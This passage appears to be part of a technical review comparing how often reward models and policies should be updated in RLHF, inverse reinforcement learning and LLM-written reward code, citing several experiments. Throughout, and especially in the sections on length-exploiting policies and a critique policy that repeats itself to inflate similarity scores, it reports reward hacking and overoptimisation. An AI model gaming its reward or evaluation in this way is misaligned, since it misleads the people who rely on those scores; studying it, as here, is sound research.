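None of these experiments tested a fast reward model. In the idealised proof, the policy makes a full best response while the reward model takes small steps. In a further simulation with neural networks, the policy took 15 steps before each reward-model update. Gauthier and colleagues measured the curvature of the reward model's loss at 81 points in a run and found a downward-curving direction every time. A model at a minimum of its loss has no such direction, so the reward model was apparently never at its best response. The collapse they observed could therefore have happened partly because the reward model lagged behind the policy.

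The tests of capacity and memory help separate the explanations. A reward model with two hidden layers of 32 units led the policy far from the optimum. Widening the layers to 256 units largely eliminated this collapse without changing the training schedule. Capacity was therefore a large part of the problem in this setting, though a wider network may also learn faster at the same learning rate.

They then went back to the small network and varied how much data it kept. Buffers of 1, 50 and 500 samples didn't consistently prevent collapse, but keeping the full history let the policy approach the optimum. With five new samples per round, even the buffer of 500 covered only the last 100 of 4,000 rounds. Old samples helped because the true utility never changed and the labels had no noise. Reward models share this fixed target with world models. Keeping everything also dilutes each new batch,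 so the successful reward model probably responded more slowly to the newest outputs, which suggests that fresher data or faster updates aren't always better.

### Foresighted policy optimisation

Foresighted policy optimisation (FPO) adds a cheap estimate of the missing term to the policy's reward. It estimates whether a response's own score would rise or fall if the reward model trained on that response. With labels that measure utility directly, the correction for a response y is proportional to

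$$-\big(r_\phi(y) - U(y)\big)\,\big\|\nabla_\phi r_\phi(y)\big\|^2$$

Overrated responses lose reward and underrated ones gain it, especially where one training example would move the score a lot.

The formula contains true utility, which is unknown during real training. A second version instead estimates the error from the reward model's latest update. If a response scored 5 before the update and 4 after it, FPO treats it as still overrated and lowers its score further, in effect extrapolating the reward model's change. The method therefore depends on the reward model's speed, because a frozen one has no recent change to extrapolate from.

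The language-model test used Llama-3.2-1B as the policy, a reward model with only its final layer trainable, and a frozen copy of Llama in place of human labellers. For each of 500 prompts, the policy wrote eight short responses and trained on the one with the best corrected score. Another AI model compared answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Excluding ties, FPO beat standard iterative RLHF 63% of the time with access to the frozen model's preferences and 55% of the time without it.

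The 55% is the fairer measure, since the other version had extra information about the right answer when it chose responses. The advantage is small, and all the training runs used the same random seed. The frozen Llama model also scored responses by the probability it assigned them, so a better TruthfulQA score doesn't directly show that the policy came closer to the utility in the labels. The experiment makes FPO look promising, but the mathematics and the small simulations provide more of the evidence that speed alone can fail.

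### If the standards or the prompts change

One disturbance test on the robot arm changed the forearm, and the other changed the targets. The tests suggest two hypotheses about language models, but both hypotheses are based on analogy and haven't been tested.

A change in labelling standards is like the robot's new forearm. If a company tells its labellers to stop rewarding flattery, many old labels become wrong, so a fast reward model trained mainly on recent labels should recover sooner than a slow one trained on the whole pool. But discarding old data costs more here than it did for the robot, because people have to replace the labels. It might be cheaper to relabel only the comparisons that were decided by flattery, much as some world-model methods delete only the samples near a change.

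A change in prompts corresponds to the robot's moved targets. If users start asking for legal letters instead of poems, the old comparisons remain correct, so a fast policy paired with a slow reward model that has a broad pool of labels should adapt sooner. This hypothesis is less certain, because the robot had the exact reward for its new targets from the start. A reward model trained on few legal letters has no exact reward for them, and a fast policy could exploit its mistakes before new labels arrive. The prediction should hold only if the old comparisons already cover the new kind of prompt reasonably well.

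Both hypotheses would be fairly easy to test with a gold reward model. Researchers could change the gold model's standards or the mix of prompts halfway through a run and measure how quickly the gold score recovers. They would need to vary the policy's steps per refresh separately from the age of the labels, because the robot tests changed both at once.

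## What happens when the reward model is refreshed more or less often during language-model training?

Experiments with language models mostly find that refreshing the reward model works better than leaving it fixed, but their results differ on how often to refresh it. Much of the difference seems to come from which labels each refresh uses. More frequent refreshes helped when they used new labels on the current policy's output, and hurt in a test where they only reworked old labels.

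The case for refreshing the reward model goes back to Christiano and colleagues, whose Pong agent sometimes learned only to defend when all its labels came from the start of training. They compared early labels with labels spread over the whole run, so their result doesn't show how often to refresh it.

### Refreshing without new labels

Ackermann and colleagues tested refreshing the reward model without adding labels. A reward model fitted to the starting policy's responses usually isn't the best one for later responses, however many labels it was trained on. This error carries into the policy's gradient, so more reinforcement learning doesn't correct it either.

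Their remedy reweights the old comparisons. A pair of responses to a prompt x counts in proportion to

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(y_w|x)\,\pi_{\text{now}}(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_w|x)\,\pi_{\text{start}}(y_l|x)}$$

If the current policy is three times as likely as the starting policy to write the winner and half as likely to write the loser, the pair's loss is multiplied by 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. The probability that a person prefers the winner cancels out of this ratio because it doesn't depend on which policy wrote the text. On average, the weighted loss equals the loss on fresh comparisons from the current policy.

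The correction had a large effect in a toy problem where the policy picked points in a square. The true reward had many peaks, and the reward model had only four hidden units, so it couldn't fit the reward across the whole square at once. Ordinary training raised the true reward and then lowered it. When the researchers reweighted the data and retrained the reward model every 200,000 samples, it became accurate near the policy's current position, and the policy came close to the optimum in three stages.

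In the language-model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues used a gold reward model to label about 278,000 pairs of responses from the starting policy. After every 100,000 responses during training, they retrained the reward model on the reweighted pairs, reset the value function and moved the KL penalty's reference point to the current policy. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and answering short chatbot requests. The table gives the percentage of answers that the gold model preferred to the dataset's reference answers. A two-stage run includes one refresh, and a three-stage run includes two.

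| Policy and task | No refresh | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries (three seeds) | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Pythia 1B, chatbot | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chatbot | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

A longer series with Pythia 1B, on a single seed, shows diminishing returns. The win rate rose from 59.7% with ordinary PPO to 68.6% with two stages, 71.7% with three, 74.4% with four and 74.9% with five. Extra training doesn't explain the gain, at least up to three stages, because the PPO run used as many responses as the three-stage run.

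### How much did the new reward model contribute?

The corrected reward model may account for less of the improvement than these results suggest. Raw weights are hard to use with whole responses because the ratios multiply over every token. If the current policy is 5% less likely to write each token of two 50-token summaries, the pair's weight is 0.95^100, or about 0.006. A few pairs could then dominate the training data.

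Ackermann and colleagues therefore flattened the weights by capping them at about 10 and raising them to the power 0.001. A pair that the current policy is a billion times less likely to write keeps about 98% of its weight, and no pair gains more than about 0.2%, so the retrained reward model learned from almost the same data as the original. Making the exponent up to 30 times larger gave win rates between 70.0% and 74.3%, with no clear trend, compared with 64.4% for PPO.

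They also tested parts of the refresh separately. When they moved the KL reference but kept the original reward model, the policy won 67.5% of comparisons, against 68.6% for the full two-stage method. Resetting only the value function and optimiser gave 60.0%. These runs used one seed each, and results in the three-seed experiment varied by about three points, so the 1.1-point gap could easily be noise. Most of the benefit of the first refresh seems to come from letting the policy move further.

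The formula for the best response to a KL penalty shows what moving the reference does. If the reward model stays the same and each of m stages trains to convergence, the final policy is

$$\pi_{m+1}(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_1(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(m\,r_\phi(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

A single stage with a penalty of β/m would reach the same policy. In practice the stages don't fully converge, and the path taken may affect the result. A weaker penalty improved ordinary PPO, but not to the level of the full method.

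### Why fewer refreshes ended better

Ackermann and colleagues also varied the number of responses between reward-model refreshes. Longer gaps led to a higher gold score, both at the end of training and at the same KL divergence from the starting policy. A gap of 10,000 responses did much worse than one of 100,000. Shorter gaps had some advantage early on, so they might suit a run with a small budget.

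The value function (PPO's critic) is a likely reason. Each new reward model changes what the value function has to predict, and here the value function was also retrained from scratch after each refresh. Its loss stayed high for roughly the first 20,000 responses after a refresh, so the policy always trains with a poor value function if refreshes come every 10,000 responses, but only about a fifth of the time if they come every 100,000.

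Each refresh of the reward model took 52 minutes, compared with 169 minutes of policy training per 100,000 responses. At one refresh per 10,000 responses, developers would spend 52 minutes training the reward model for every 17 minutes training the policy.

This is good evidence against the idea that a faster reward model is always better, but it comes from a setting in which each refresh did some harm and brought no new information. Refreshing more often increased the harm without adding any labels. The result may also not apply to GRPO, which has no value function for a refresh to disrupt.

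Training the reward model on the current policy's own responses didn't reliably help either when the labels were poor. As a baseline, Ackermann and colleagues implemented a 2024 method by Lang and colleagues that samples ten new replies to each prompt, groups those with the same meaning, and trains the reward model to prefer a reply from the largest group. The resulting policies did worse than ordinary PPO in three of four tests. On Pythia 1B summaries, for example, they scored 57.1% against PPO's 62.9%. The most common answer isn't necessarily the best, so a reward model trained to prefer it can learn the wrong preferences even when its training data comes from the current policy.

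### New labels after every batch

*Efficient Exploration at Scale*, from Google DeepMind, compares schedules in which refreshes do bring new labels. The policy was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. A much larger reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices, simulated the people. The main schedules were:

- **Offline.** The simulator compares responses from the starting policy, up to 200,000 pairs. The reward model trains on these choices, and the policy then trains against it.
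- **Periodic.** The simulator labels 25,600 pairs at a time, which makes about eight rounds. In every round, both models start again from their original parameters and train on all the choices so far.
- **Online.** The simulator labels 64 pairs at a time, which makes about 3,100 rounds. Both models continue from their current parameters and change a little in each round.

Periodic and online training both did much better than offline training with the same number of choices. The DeepMind team reports that the advantage of periodic training grows as the period shrinks, until the repeated retraining takes too much compute. Online training avoids repeated retraining by updating both models incrementally.

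In each online round, the policy writes sixteen responses to each of 64 prompts, and the simulator compares two of them for each prompt. The reward model takes one training step on the simulator's choices. The policy then trains on scores from the updated reward model, using the same 64 prompts and 64 others.

This is the strongest evidence here for frequent refreshes, but it doesn't isolate the effect of frequency. Periodic training restarts both models, while online training continues from where they were. The two methods also differ in which response pairs the policy learns from.

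### Collapse in online training

In earlier online methods, the policy's win rate collapsed after some number of batches. Developers could go back to a policy from before the collapse or use a lower learning rate to delay the collapse, but both options gave worse results than the DeepMind team's solution, which it calls an affirmative nudge.

The policy learns from pairs of responses. If the reward model gives response Y a probability p of beating response Y′, the training signal for Y is

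$$p - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon$$

where ε is a small positive number. Suppose p is 0.7. Without the nudge, the better response gets a signal of +0.2 and the worse one −0.2. With ε = 0.05, they get +0.25 and −0.15.

A plausible explanation is that making one response less likely makes everything else more likely, including text that the reward model has never scored. The nudge shifts probability towards responses that the policy wrote. The difference in speed between the policy and the reward model probably wasn't the whole cause of the collapse. Slowing the policy delayed the collapse, but the nudge prevented it without a lower learning rate.

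The online method does restrain the policy in another way. Its KL penalty pulls the policy towards a running average of its own recent parameters:

$$\bar\theta_{t+1} = \eta\,\bar\theta_t + (1-\eta)\,\theta_{t+1}$$

With η = 0.99 and steady movement, the average trails the policy by about 99 steps. The penalty therefore depends on how fast the policy is moving, not how far it has moved since the start. The reference point used by Ackermann and colleagues has a similar effect but moves in large jumps. Although the two methods have very different refresh schedules, both let the policy move far from its starting point while penalizing large recent changes.

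### Which responses to compare

A reward model can also keep up with the policy by getting more information from each label. In the most efficient version of the DeepMind method, the reward model has 100 extra scoring heads, small networks whose predictions can differ. The system sends the simulator the pair of responses whose predicted outcome varies most across the heads. For a prompt asking whether a remark about drinking water was positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral."

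With this selection, fewer than 20,000 choices were enough to match offline training on 200,000, which is already a large reduction. The team projects a thousandfold reduction at a million choices, but only by extending fitted curves well beyond the data. In the earlier toy model, the reward model's error depended on how far the policy moved per label. Choosing more informative labels should help in much the same way as collecting more.

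Updating after every comparison can still fail if the comparisons are badly chosen. Li and Yan (2025) prove this in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* for an algorithm that fully refits the reward model and re-optimises the policy after each label. Suppose response A is worth 1 and responses B and C are worth 0. The algorithm favours responses that might be much better than a baseline, which in this example mostly produces A.

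If the first comparison happens to be between B and C, the algorithm learns nothing about how either compares with A. Both still look promising, so the policy writes them almost exclusively, and the next comparison is again between B and C. With probability of at least 16%, the policy stays well short of the optimum for

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\exp(r_{\max}/\beta)$$

rounds, where r_max is the largest reward the algorithm considers possible. With r_max = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 11,000 comparisons. Li and Yan solve the problem by comparing a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and by using the current policy as the new baseline each time.

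### Reward models that label their own data

Some systems update the reward model at every step without outside labels. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, the policy writes a group of responses to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the policy updates. The reward model then updates its scoring layer and an attention module, using the policy's latest internal activations. It takes its labels from its own scores, treating the highest-scoring response in each group as the winner and the lowest-scoring one as the loser. This raised the win rate on the chatbot benchmark AlpacaEval 2 by 5.2 to 8.0 points over the same algorithm with a fixed reward model.

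Labels of this kind can't directly correct a reward model that has ranked two responses wrongly. If the scores differ by Δ, a step on the Bradley–Terry loss widens the gap in proportion to 1 − σ(Δ), so the ranking stays the same and the reward model becomes more confident in it. Any correction has to come indirectly, from training on other responses or from the policy's activations.

In an example from *The Flip Side of RLHF*, a prompt asked for the topic of a passage about early colour film, and the policy answered "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography". Both answers are right, and their scores of 7.47 and 7.72 imply a 56% chance that a person would prefer the longer one. Training on this pair would push that probability towards 100%. Training a reward model on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring answers barely changed its average accuracy on six benchmarks from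 the original 76.0%. This experiment used a simplified version of the other paper's system that left out the policy's activations, so it tests the source of the labels and not the complete system.

Their own method compares each score with a prediction of the average score for that prompt. The prediction for the film question was 5.38, so the method treated both answers as good and did not train the reward model to separate them. The method also discards responses that score close to the average. In each round, the reward model updates first and rescores the same responses, then the policy trains on the new scores. Average accuracy rose to 77.3% with one policy and 76.7% with a weaker one.

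When the researchers froze the policy but kept updating the reward model, accuracy reached 76.5% and 76.4%, which was 0.8 and 0.3 points lower than when the policy also changed. These small differences suggest that the reward model learned more when the policy kept producing new kinds of responses.

The best learning rate for the reward model was a twentieth of the policy's. Raising it tenfold lowered average accuracy from 76.7% to 76.4%. The part that predicts the average score did best with a rate 100 times that of the rest of the reward model. This makes sense because the average score changes whenever the policy does, while the quality of a given answer does not.

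The researchers then froze the improved reward model and trained a new policy against it from the beginning. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, which adjust for the judge's tendency to favour longer answers:

| Policy | GRPO, original reward model | Trained alongside the improving reward model | Trained afterwards on the frozen, improved one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.3 | 17.9 | 20.2 |
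| Qwen3-4B | 51.7 | 53.3 | 54.2 |

A new policy trained with a fixed reward model did better than one trained with a reward model that was still adapting to it. The comparison somewhat favours the new policy, because it had the better reward model from its first step and needed an additional training run. Even so, much of the benefit of joint training here came from a generally better reward model, which the new policy could use without further refreshes.

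Another system, PRIME, alternates between training the policy and training a reward model that judges the steps of an answer. It gets labels by checking whether final answers are correct, which suits maths and code. *The Flip Side of RLHF* tested PRIME on open-ended chat, where it left both policies worse than before reinforcement learning. One policy's length-controlled win rate fell from 50.0% to 43.4%. The researchers attribute this to the lack of clear right and wrong answers in chat, so updating the reward model frequently apparently did not make up for unsuitable labels.

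### Changing the reward model's speed directly

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* comes closest to directly testing update speed. Its policy is itself a judge that reads two responses, writes a critique and picks the better response. A second model, MetaRM, acts as the reward model by scoring the critiques.

The labels come from critiques that people have already written for some of the prompts. Another language model checks whether the policy's critique makes the same main points. It can use one human critique to grade any number of new attempts, so MetaRM gets fresh labels at every step without further human work.

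In each round, the policy writes its critiques and the system grades those that have a human counterpart. MetaRM updates on these grades and then scores the remaining critiques. Finally, the policy updates on all the scores. The researchers varied MetaRM's speed and measured how accurately the trained policies judged responses, averaged over seven benchmarks:

| MetaRM | 7-billion-parameter policy | 8-billion-parameter policy |
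|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5 | 61.7 |
| Trained once, then frozen | 54.9 | 62.7 |
| Updated every round | 55.5 | 63.6 |
| Updated every round, with double the learning rate and two passes over the data | 54.1 | not reported |

The frozen MetaRM and the fastest one both did worse than the moderate one. The frozen MetaRM started out about as accurate as the updated one, but its accuracy declined as the policy's critiques changed. The fastest MetaRM gave lower accuracy than the moderate one on six of the seven benchmarks and equal accuracy on the other. The researchers conclude that adapting too fast destabilises training. The theoretical results on noise suggest a similar explanation, since a model that makes two large passes over each small batch will learn more of that batch's quirks. The differences are only one or two points, so the overall pattern is more convincing than the exact ranking.

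Fast updates also didn't protect the system from bad labels. In longer runs, the policy learned to repeat the same critique many times, which raised its measured similarity to the human critique while its choices got worse. An up-to-date MetaRM would learn to reward the repetition too. The researchers dealt with this by changing the grading instructions.

### How the systems compare

| System | Order of updates | Source of labels | Value function? |
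|---|---|---|---|
| Ackermann and colleagues | policy for 100,000 responses, then reward model | original labels, reweighted | yes, except the largest model |
| *Efficient Exploration at Scale* | reward model, then policy | new simulated choices | no |
| *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* | policy, then reward model | reward model's own scores | no |
| *The Flip Side of RLHF* | reward model, then policy | own scores against a predicted average | only inside the reward model |
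| *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* | reward model, then policy | similarity to stored human critiques | no |

In the four systems that update the reward model at every step, it probably matters little whether the policy or the reward model updates first within a round. If the policy updates first, its scores come from a reward model that is one small step out of date. The delay matters much more when there are 100,000 responses between refreshes.

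None of those four trains its policy with a separate value function that has to relearn its predictions after every refresh. That relearning probably made frequent refreshes harmful in the experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, and avoiding it may explain how the four can refresh so often.

### How to tell whether the reward model is keeping up

The most direct way to check the reward model is to measure its accuracy on pairs from the current policy. Ackermann and colleagues could do this easily because a gold model supplied the labels. With human labels, a sample of 300 comparisons gives a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, and 1,200 comparisons halve it. A small sample would reveal a sudden failure but might miss a slow decline.

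Comparing pairs of outputs is more informative than looking at average scores. In the earlier example of alignment collapse, the reward model scored the current output correctly and still pushed the policy in the wrong direction. Comparing two nearby outputs would have revealed the error.

A reward model's accuracy can fall because the model is out of date or because better responses are harder to rank. To tell which, developers can have two people label the same pairs of responses. If the two people agree with each other less often than before, the pairs have become harder. If only the reward model's accuracy has dropped, it needs better data or more training.

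Between labelled checks, developers can track how far the policy has moved since the last refresh. This needs only the probabilities that the two versions of the policy give to current responses:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{now}}}\big[\log \pi_{\text{now}}(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{refresh}}(y|x)\big]$$

They could then refresh the reward model whenever this KL divergence reaches a set value, which would mean more frequent refreshes when the policy changes quickly. They would have to choose that value from experience, for instance by recording how much the reward model's accuracy fell over earlier stretches of similar length. Some drift is unrelated to reward, so reaching the value is a better reason to collect labels than to conclude that the reward model has failed.

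The spread of scores within a group of responses is another signal that is easy to compute. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* reports that reward models often give nearly identical scores late in training, when the responses become more alike. Its method adds a loss term that forces the scores apart. It would be safer to check first whether people can still see a difference between the responses. If they can, the reward model is missing something and new labels should help; otherwise, forcing the scores apart would only amplify noise.

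In methods with a value function, developers can use the value loss to tell when the policy has recovered from a refresh. They can compare the loss with its level just before the refresh and wait for it to settle before refreshing the reward model again. They could also freeze the policy while the value function relearns, as in the value pretraining described earlier. This would remove much of the penalty for frequent refreshes, and repeating the test of refresh gaps with this change would show whether the value function caused the penalty.

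## When is it better to let the policy move fast and the reward change slowly?

Moving the policy fast and the reward slowly works best when the only way to judge a reward is to see what behaviour it produces, as in inverse reinforcement learning or when a language model writes reward functions as code. It also suits projects where people label outputs in large, infrequent batches. Its main weakness is that the policy can overoptimise the current reward before the next reward change, and this may be hard to reverse.

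### Inferring a reward from an expert's behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from examples of expert behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain them. Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, choose the reward whose best policy would be most likely to behave as the expert did:

$$\max_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{expert}}\big[\log \pi_{\theta^*(\phi)}(y|x)\big], \qquad \theta^*(\phi)=\arg\max_\theta J(\theta,\phi)$$

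They work with robots and give the policy a bonus for randomness. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, adapt the problem to language models, with the usual KL penalty. The best response to a reward then has a known formula, and the log-probability it gives to an expert's response is

$$\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x) + \frac{r_\phi(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z_\phi(x)$$

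where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Differentiating with respect to φ gives the direction in which to move the reward:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\theta^*(\phi)}}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi\big]\Big)$$

Each update to the reward model raises the scores of the expert's responses and lowers the scores of the policy's responses. The policy's responses must be sampled after it has adapted to the current reward, so the policy has to learn faster than the reward model.

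Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, the expert writes A 80% of the time, and the reference policy writes both equally often. With β = 1, the reward should score A above B by log 4, or 1.39, because the best policy for that gap writes A 80% of the time. Each update widens the gap by 0.8 − p, where p is the policy's probability of writing A. If the policy keeps up, p approaches 0.8 and the gap settles at 1.39. If the policy is slow and p stays at 0.5, every update adds 0.3. After 20 updates from zero, the gap is 6, and a policy that then caught up would write A 99.8% of the time.

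In IRL, a leading reward model can also follow its plain gradient once the policy has converged, without the usual correction for how the policy will respond. Li and colleagues prove that the nested problem is equivalent to a zero-sum game, in which the policy minimises exactly what the reward maximises, and the plain gradient is enough in such games.

Training the policy to convergence before every reward update would be expensive, so Zeng and colleagues alternate one policy step with one reward step. The policy is still the faster learner. With the reward fixed, each policy step shrinks the gap between the policy's values and those of its best response by a factor of at least γ, the discount factor. If each reward update moves φ by at most δ, their proof implies that this gap eventually stays below about

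$$\frac{2L\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

where L measures how strongly the reward parameters affect the values. As in the toy case in the first section, the lag is proportional to how far the leader moves per step. With K updates of each learner and a reward step proportional to 1/√K, the policy's average distance from its best response shrinks like 1/√K, and so does the average squared gradient of the reward's objective.

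Using two step sizes takes far fewer inner rounds than nesting the updates. In *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025), a nested version of the algorithm runs slightly more inner rounds before each reward update than before the previous one, so a thousand reward updates take about 500,000 inner rounds, compared with 1,000 for the version that uses two step sizes.

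Zeng and colleagues trained the policy for 10 episodes per reward update and gave the reward network a learning rate 30 times smaller than the policy's. With a single demonstration and a reward that depended only on the robot's state, the policies reached 79% to 101% of the expert's return on five simulated robots. They did slightly better than the closest rival method on four of the five. The researchers didn't test a reward that changed quickly, so the results support the method more than the choice of speeds.

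The inferred reward was also reusable. Zeng and colleagues learned a reward from a healthy simulated ant and used it to train a new policy for an ant with two disabled legs. That policy scored 188, compared with 156 for the best other method and 320 for training on the true reward. Citing earlier work, they explain that adversarial discriminators usually fail at this because they depend too much on the policy they trained with.

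### Demonstrations and language models

Ordinary fine-tuning also learns from demonstrations and is much simpler. But it never trains the policy on its own output, where a small mistake can lead to situations that the demonstrations don't cover. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) cites a bound on the resulting loss that grows with the square of the task's length.

The language-model versions of IRL mostly don't wait for the policy to converge. When Li and colleagues trained an explicit reward model, they fitted it once on the whole dataset and then trained the policy. The result beat fine-tuning, but the reward model was trained only on responses from the starting policy, so this wasn't really the algorithm the theory describes.

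Their other method has no separate reward model. It defines the reward through the language model's own probabilities, so the policy and reward always update together, but the responses it trains on can still become outdated. With a 7-billion-parameter model and four passes over the data, generating new responses 2, 10 or 16 times gave average benchmark scores of 61.02, 61.03 and 60.25, up from 59.48 before training. Generating responses more often made little difference here, and Li and colleagues suggest that doing so too often adds variance.

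Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *rePIRL*, update the reward and the policy once each per batch and use weights to correct for the unconverged policy. Their reward model scores the individual tokens of a reasoning chain. A chain τ from the policy counts in proportion to

$$w = \frac{\exp(r_\phi(\tau))}{\pi_\theta(\tau)}$$

so a chain that the best response would write more often than the current policy does counts for more. The correction is cheap, but it is reliable only if the policy is already fairly close to its best response. Otherwise one long chain can dominate the batch, the same problem that Ackermann and colleagues had with their weights. RARO, the adversarial method of Cai and colleagues, rests on the same kind of gradient, and it too uses the current policy in place of the converged one.

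The clearest evidence against a slow reward in this family comes from Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal's *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026). Their reward is a small classifier that separates GPT-5.1's demonstrations from the responses of a 3-billion-parameter policy. It uses only eight features of a response: ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness, five topic proportions and length. They either froze the classifier after its first fit or refitted it on every batch, and they tested both versions again without the length feature. The table shows how often the trained policy beat the original model, as a percentage of decided comparisons.

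| Starting policy | Features | Frozen reward | Refitted every batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | with length | 67.0 | 72.1 |
| Fine-tuned on demonstrations | with length | 58.1 | 85.8 |
| Original model | without length | 83.2 | 84.6 |
| Fine-tuned on demonstrations | without length | 83.7 | 84.6 |

In the worst case, the frozen classifier had learned to score longer responses as more expert. The policy's average response grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, while the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the classifier ranked an expert's response above the policy's only about 8% of the time. A KL penalty throughout training didn't prevent this.

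Without the length feature, freezing the reward made the result only about one point worse. For the policy that started from the original model, removing the feature helped far more than refitting did. A slow reward is therefore much safer if it has no easy shortcut, though developers may not know it has one until a policy finds it. Each result comes from a single training run and a single AI judge, but a 28-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

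### Reward functions written as code

*Eureka* (2023) had GPT-4 write reward functions for simulated robots as code. The system trains a policy on each candidate function, measures how well the policy does the task, and returns the best function to GPT-4 with a summary of the training run. GPT-4 then writes improved versions, and the cycle repeats. The resulting rewards matched or beat human-written ones on every task in the Isaac benchmark and on 15 of 20 tasks in the Dexterity benchmark.

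The reward has to change slowly in this loop, because nobody knows how good a candidate reward is until a policy has trained on it. With 16 candidates per round, changing the reward five times takes 80 training runs. Reading a candidate's code is a poor substitute for training on it, since most of *Eureka*'s rewards correlated only weakly with the human-written ones and still outperformed them. Short training runs could also mislead, because a reward for leaning forward may get a robot moving sooner than a reward for balance, but then make it fall over.

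This is the most defensible way to let the reward lead. The search measures each candidate reward after the policy has adapted to it, so the result includes the policy's response without requiring a total derivative. The search also judges candidates by success at the task, whereas a reward model that leads by minimising its prediction loss, as in the RLHF version of *PARL*, can lower that loss by steering the policy towards predictable output. But the search needs a trustworthy measure of success. It is easy to check whether a robot has turned the tap, while the equivalent test for a chatbot is another round of human evaluation.

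Some successors keep the same loop but change the reward less in each round. *An Automated Reinforcement Learning Reward Design Framework with Large Language Model* (2025), which covers groups of vehicles driving in formation, notes that successive versions of the reward code can differ widely, so its prompts steer the language model towards refining the current best version. *EvoNav* (2026), a robot navigation system, gives the language model several performance measures after each training round so that it can edit the part of the code that causes a particular weakness.

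Other methods adjust the reward while the policy is still learning. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes ROSKA and LaRes, which search over rewards and policies together, and AHRS, which keeps the terms of the reward fixed and changes their weights according to how much each currently helps. These methods avoid training every policy from scratch, but they make candidate rewards harder to evaluate, since a reward may look good only because the policy trained on it was already good at the start.

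The same timing question arises when the reward comes from a rubric, a list of written criteria that a judge model uses to score responses. A second language model can learn to write better rubrics. *EvoRubrics* (2026) updates the policy and the rubric writer at every step. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) instead trains the policy until its responses persistently receive nearly identical scores, which leave GRPO almost nothing to learn from. It then switches to training the rubric writer, and returns to the policy when the rubrics stop improving.

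That rule lets the policy learn what it can from one reward before the reward changes, but it wouldn't catch every failure. A policy that exploits length can still produce responses with widely different scores, so the rule wouldn't trigger a change of rubric.

### Human labels that arrive in batches

People can't label responses as fast as a policy generates them. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes repeated rounds of labelling and retraining as effective but slow and expensive. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) says that updating a large language model is also expensive, so it assumes very large batches of labels between policy updates.

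Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes an early example of training in rounds. Anthropic retrained its reward models and policies roughly weekly on fresh comparisons. Meta's Llama 2 project also trained in rounds. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) says both projects showed that this approach improves models considerably, but notes that outsiders don't have full access to their data or training details.

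Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) published a clear example of a fast policy and a slow reward in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy, using labels from a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In each round, they added labels on responses to 1,000 prompts, retrained a small reward model and then trained the policy for 6,000 steps.

In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved about 200 nats of KL divergence from its starting point. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at high KL, although some overoptimisation remained. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. Wolf and colleagues didn't compare this schedule with more frequent refreshes, so they show that slow refreshing can work, but not that it works best.

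### What a fast reward model costs

A reward model that reacts strongly to each new label also reacts to its errors. Suppose the reward model is a single number, and each update moves it a fraction η of the way towards a new label with random error of standard deviation s. Once it settles, its own error has a standard deviation of

$$s\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{2-\eta}}$$

which is 0.23s for η = 0.1 and 0.58s for η = 0.5. The fastest version of MetaRM may have had this problem.

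Fast updates can also erase the reward model's ability to judge earlier outputs. Cai and colleagues' critic stopped detecting old tricks when it had no store of past answers. A reward model that changes rarely keeps the ability it has, so the policy can't gain by returning to outputs that an earlier version would have penalized.

People also can't label data fast enough to update the reward model at every step, so fast systems often generate their own labels. *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026) tested a single model that learned both to write programs and to judge them, using information from running the code. Compared with training on the execution results alone, this method improved performance on the training problems but not on unseen ones, and the model's outputs became steadily shorter. Sharing one set of weights between the two roles may have contributed to these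 results, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of update speed.

Finally, scores from different versions of a reward model aren't comparable. If the average score rises from 2.1 to 2.6 after a refresh, the policy may have improved, or the new model may give everything half a point more. Retraining can also change the spread of scores. Wolf and colleagues had to standardise the scores before comparing their reward models with the gold one. A constant shift cancels out within a single GRPO group, but it still makes the learning curve unreliable, and that curve is the easiest way to choose when to stop.

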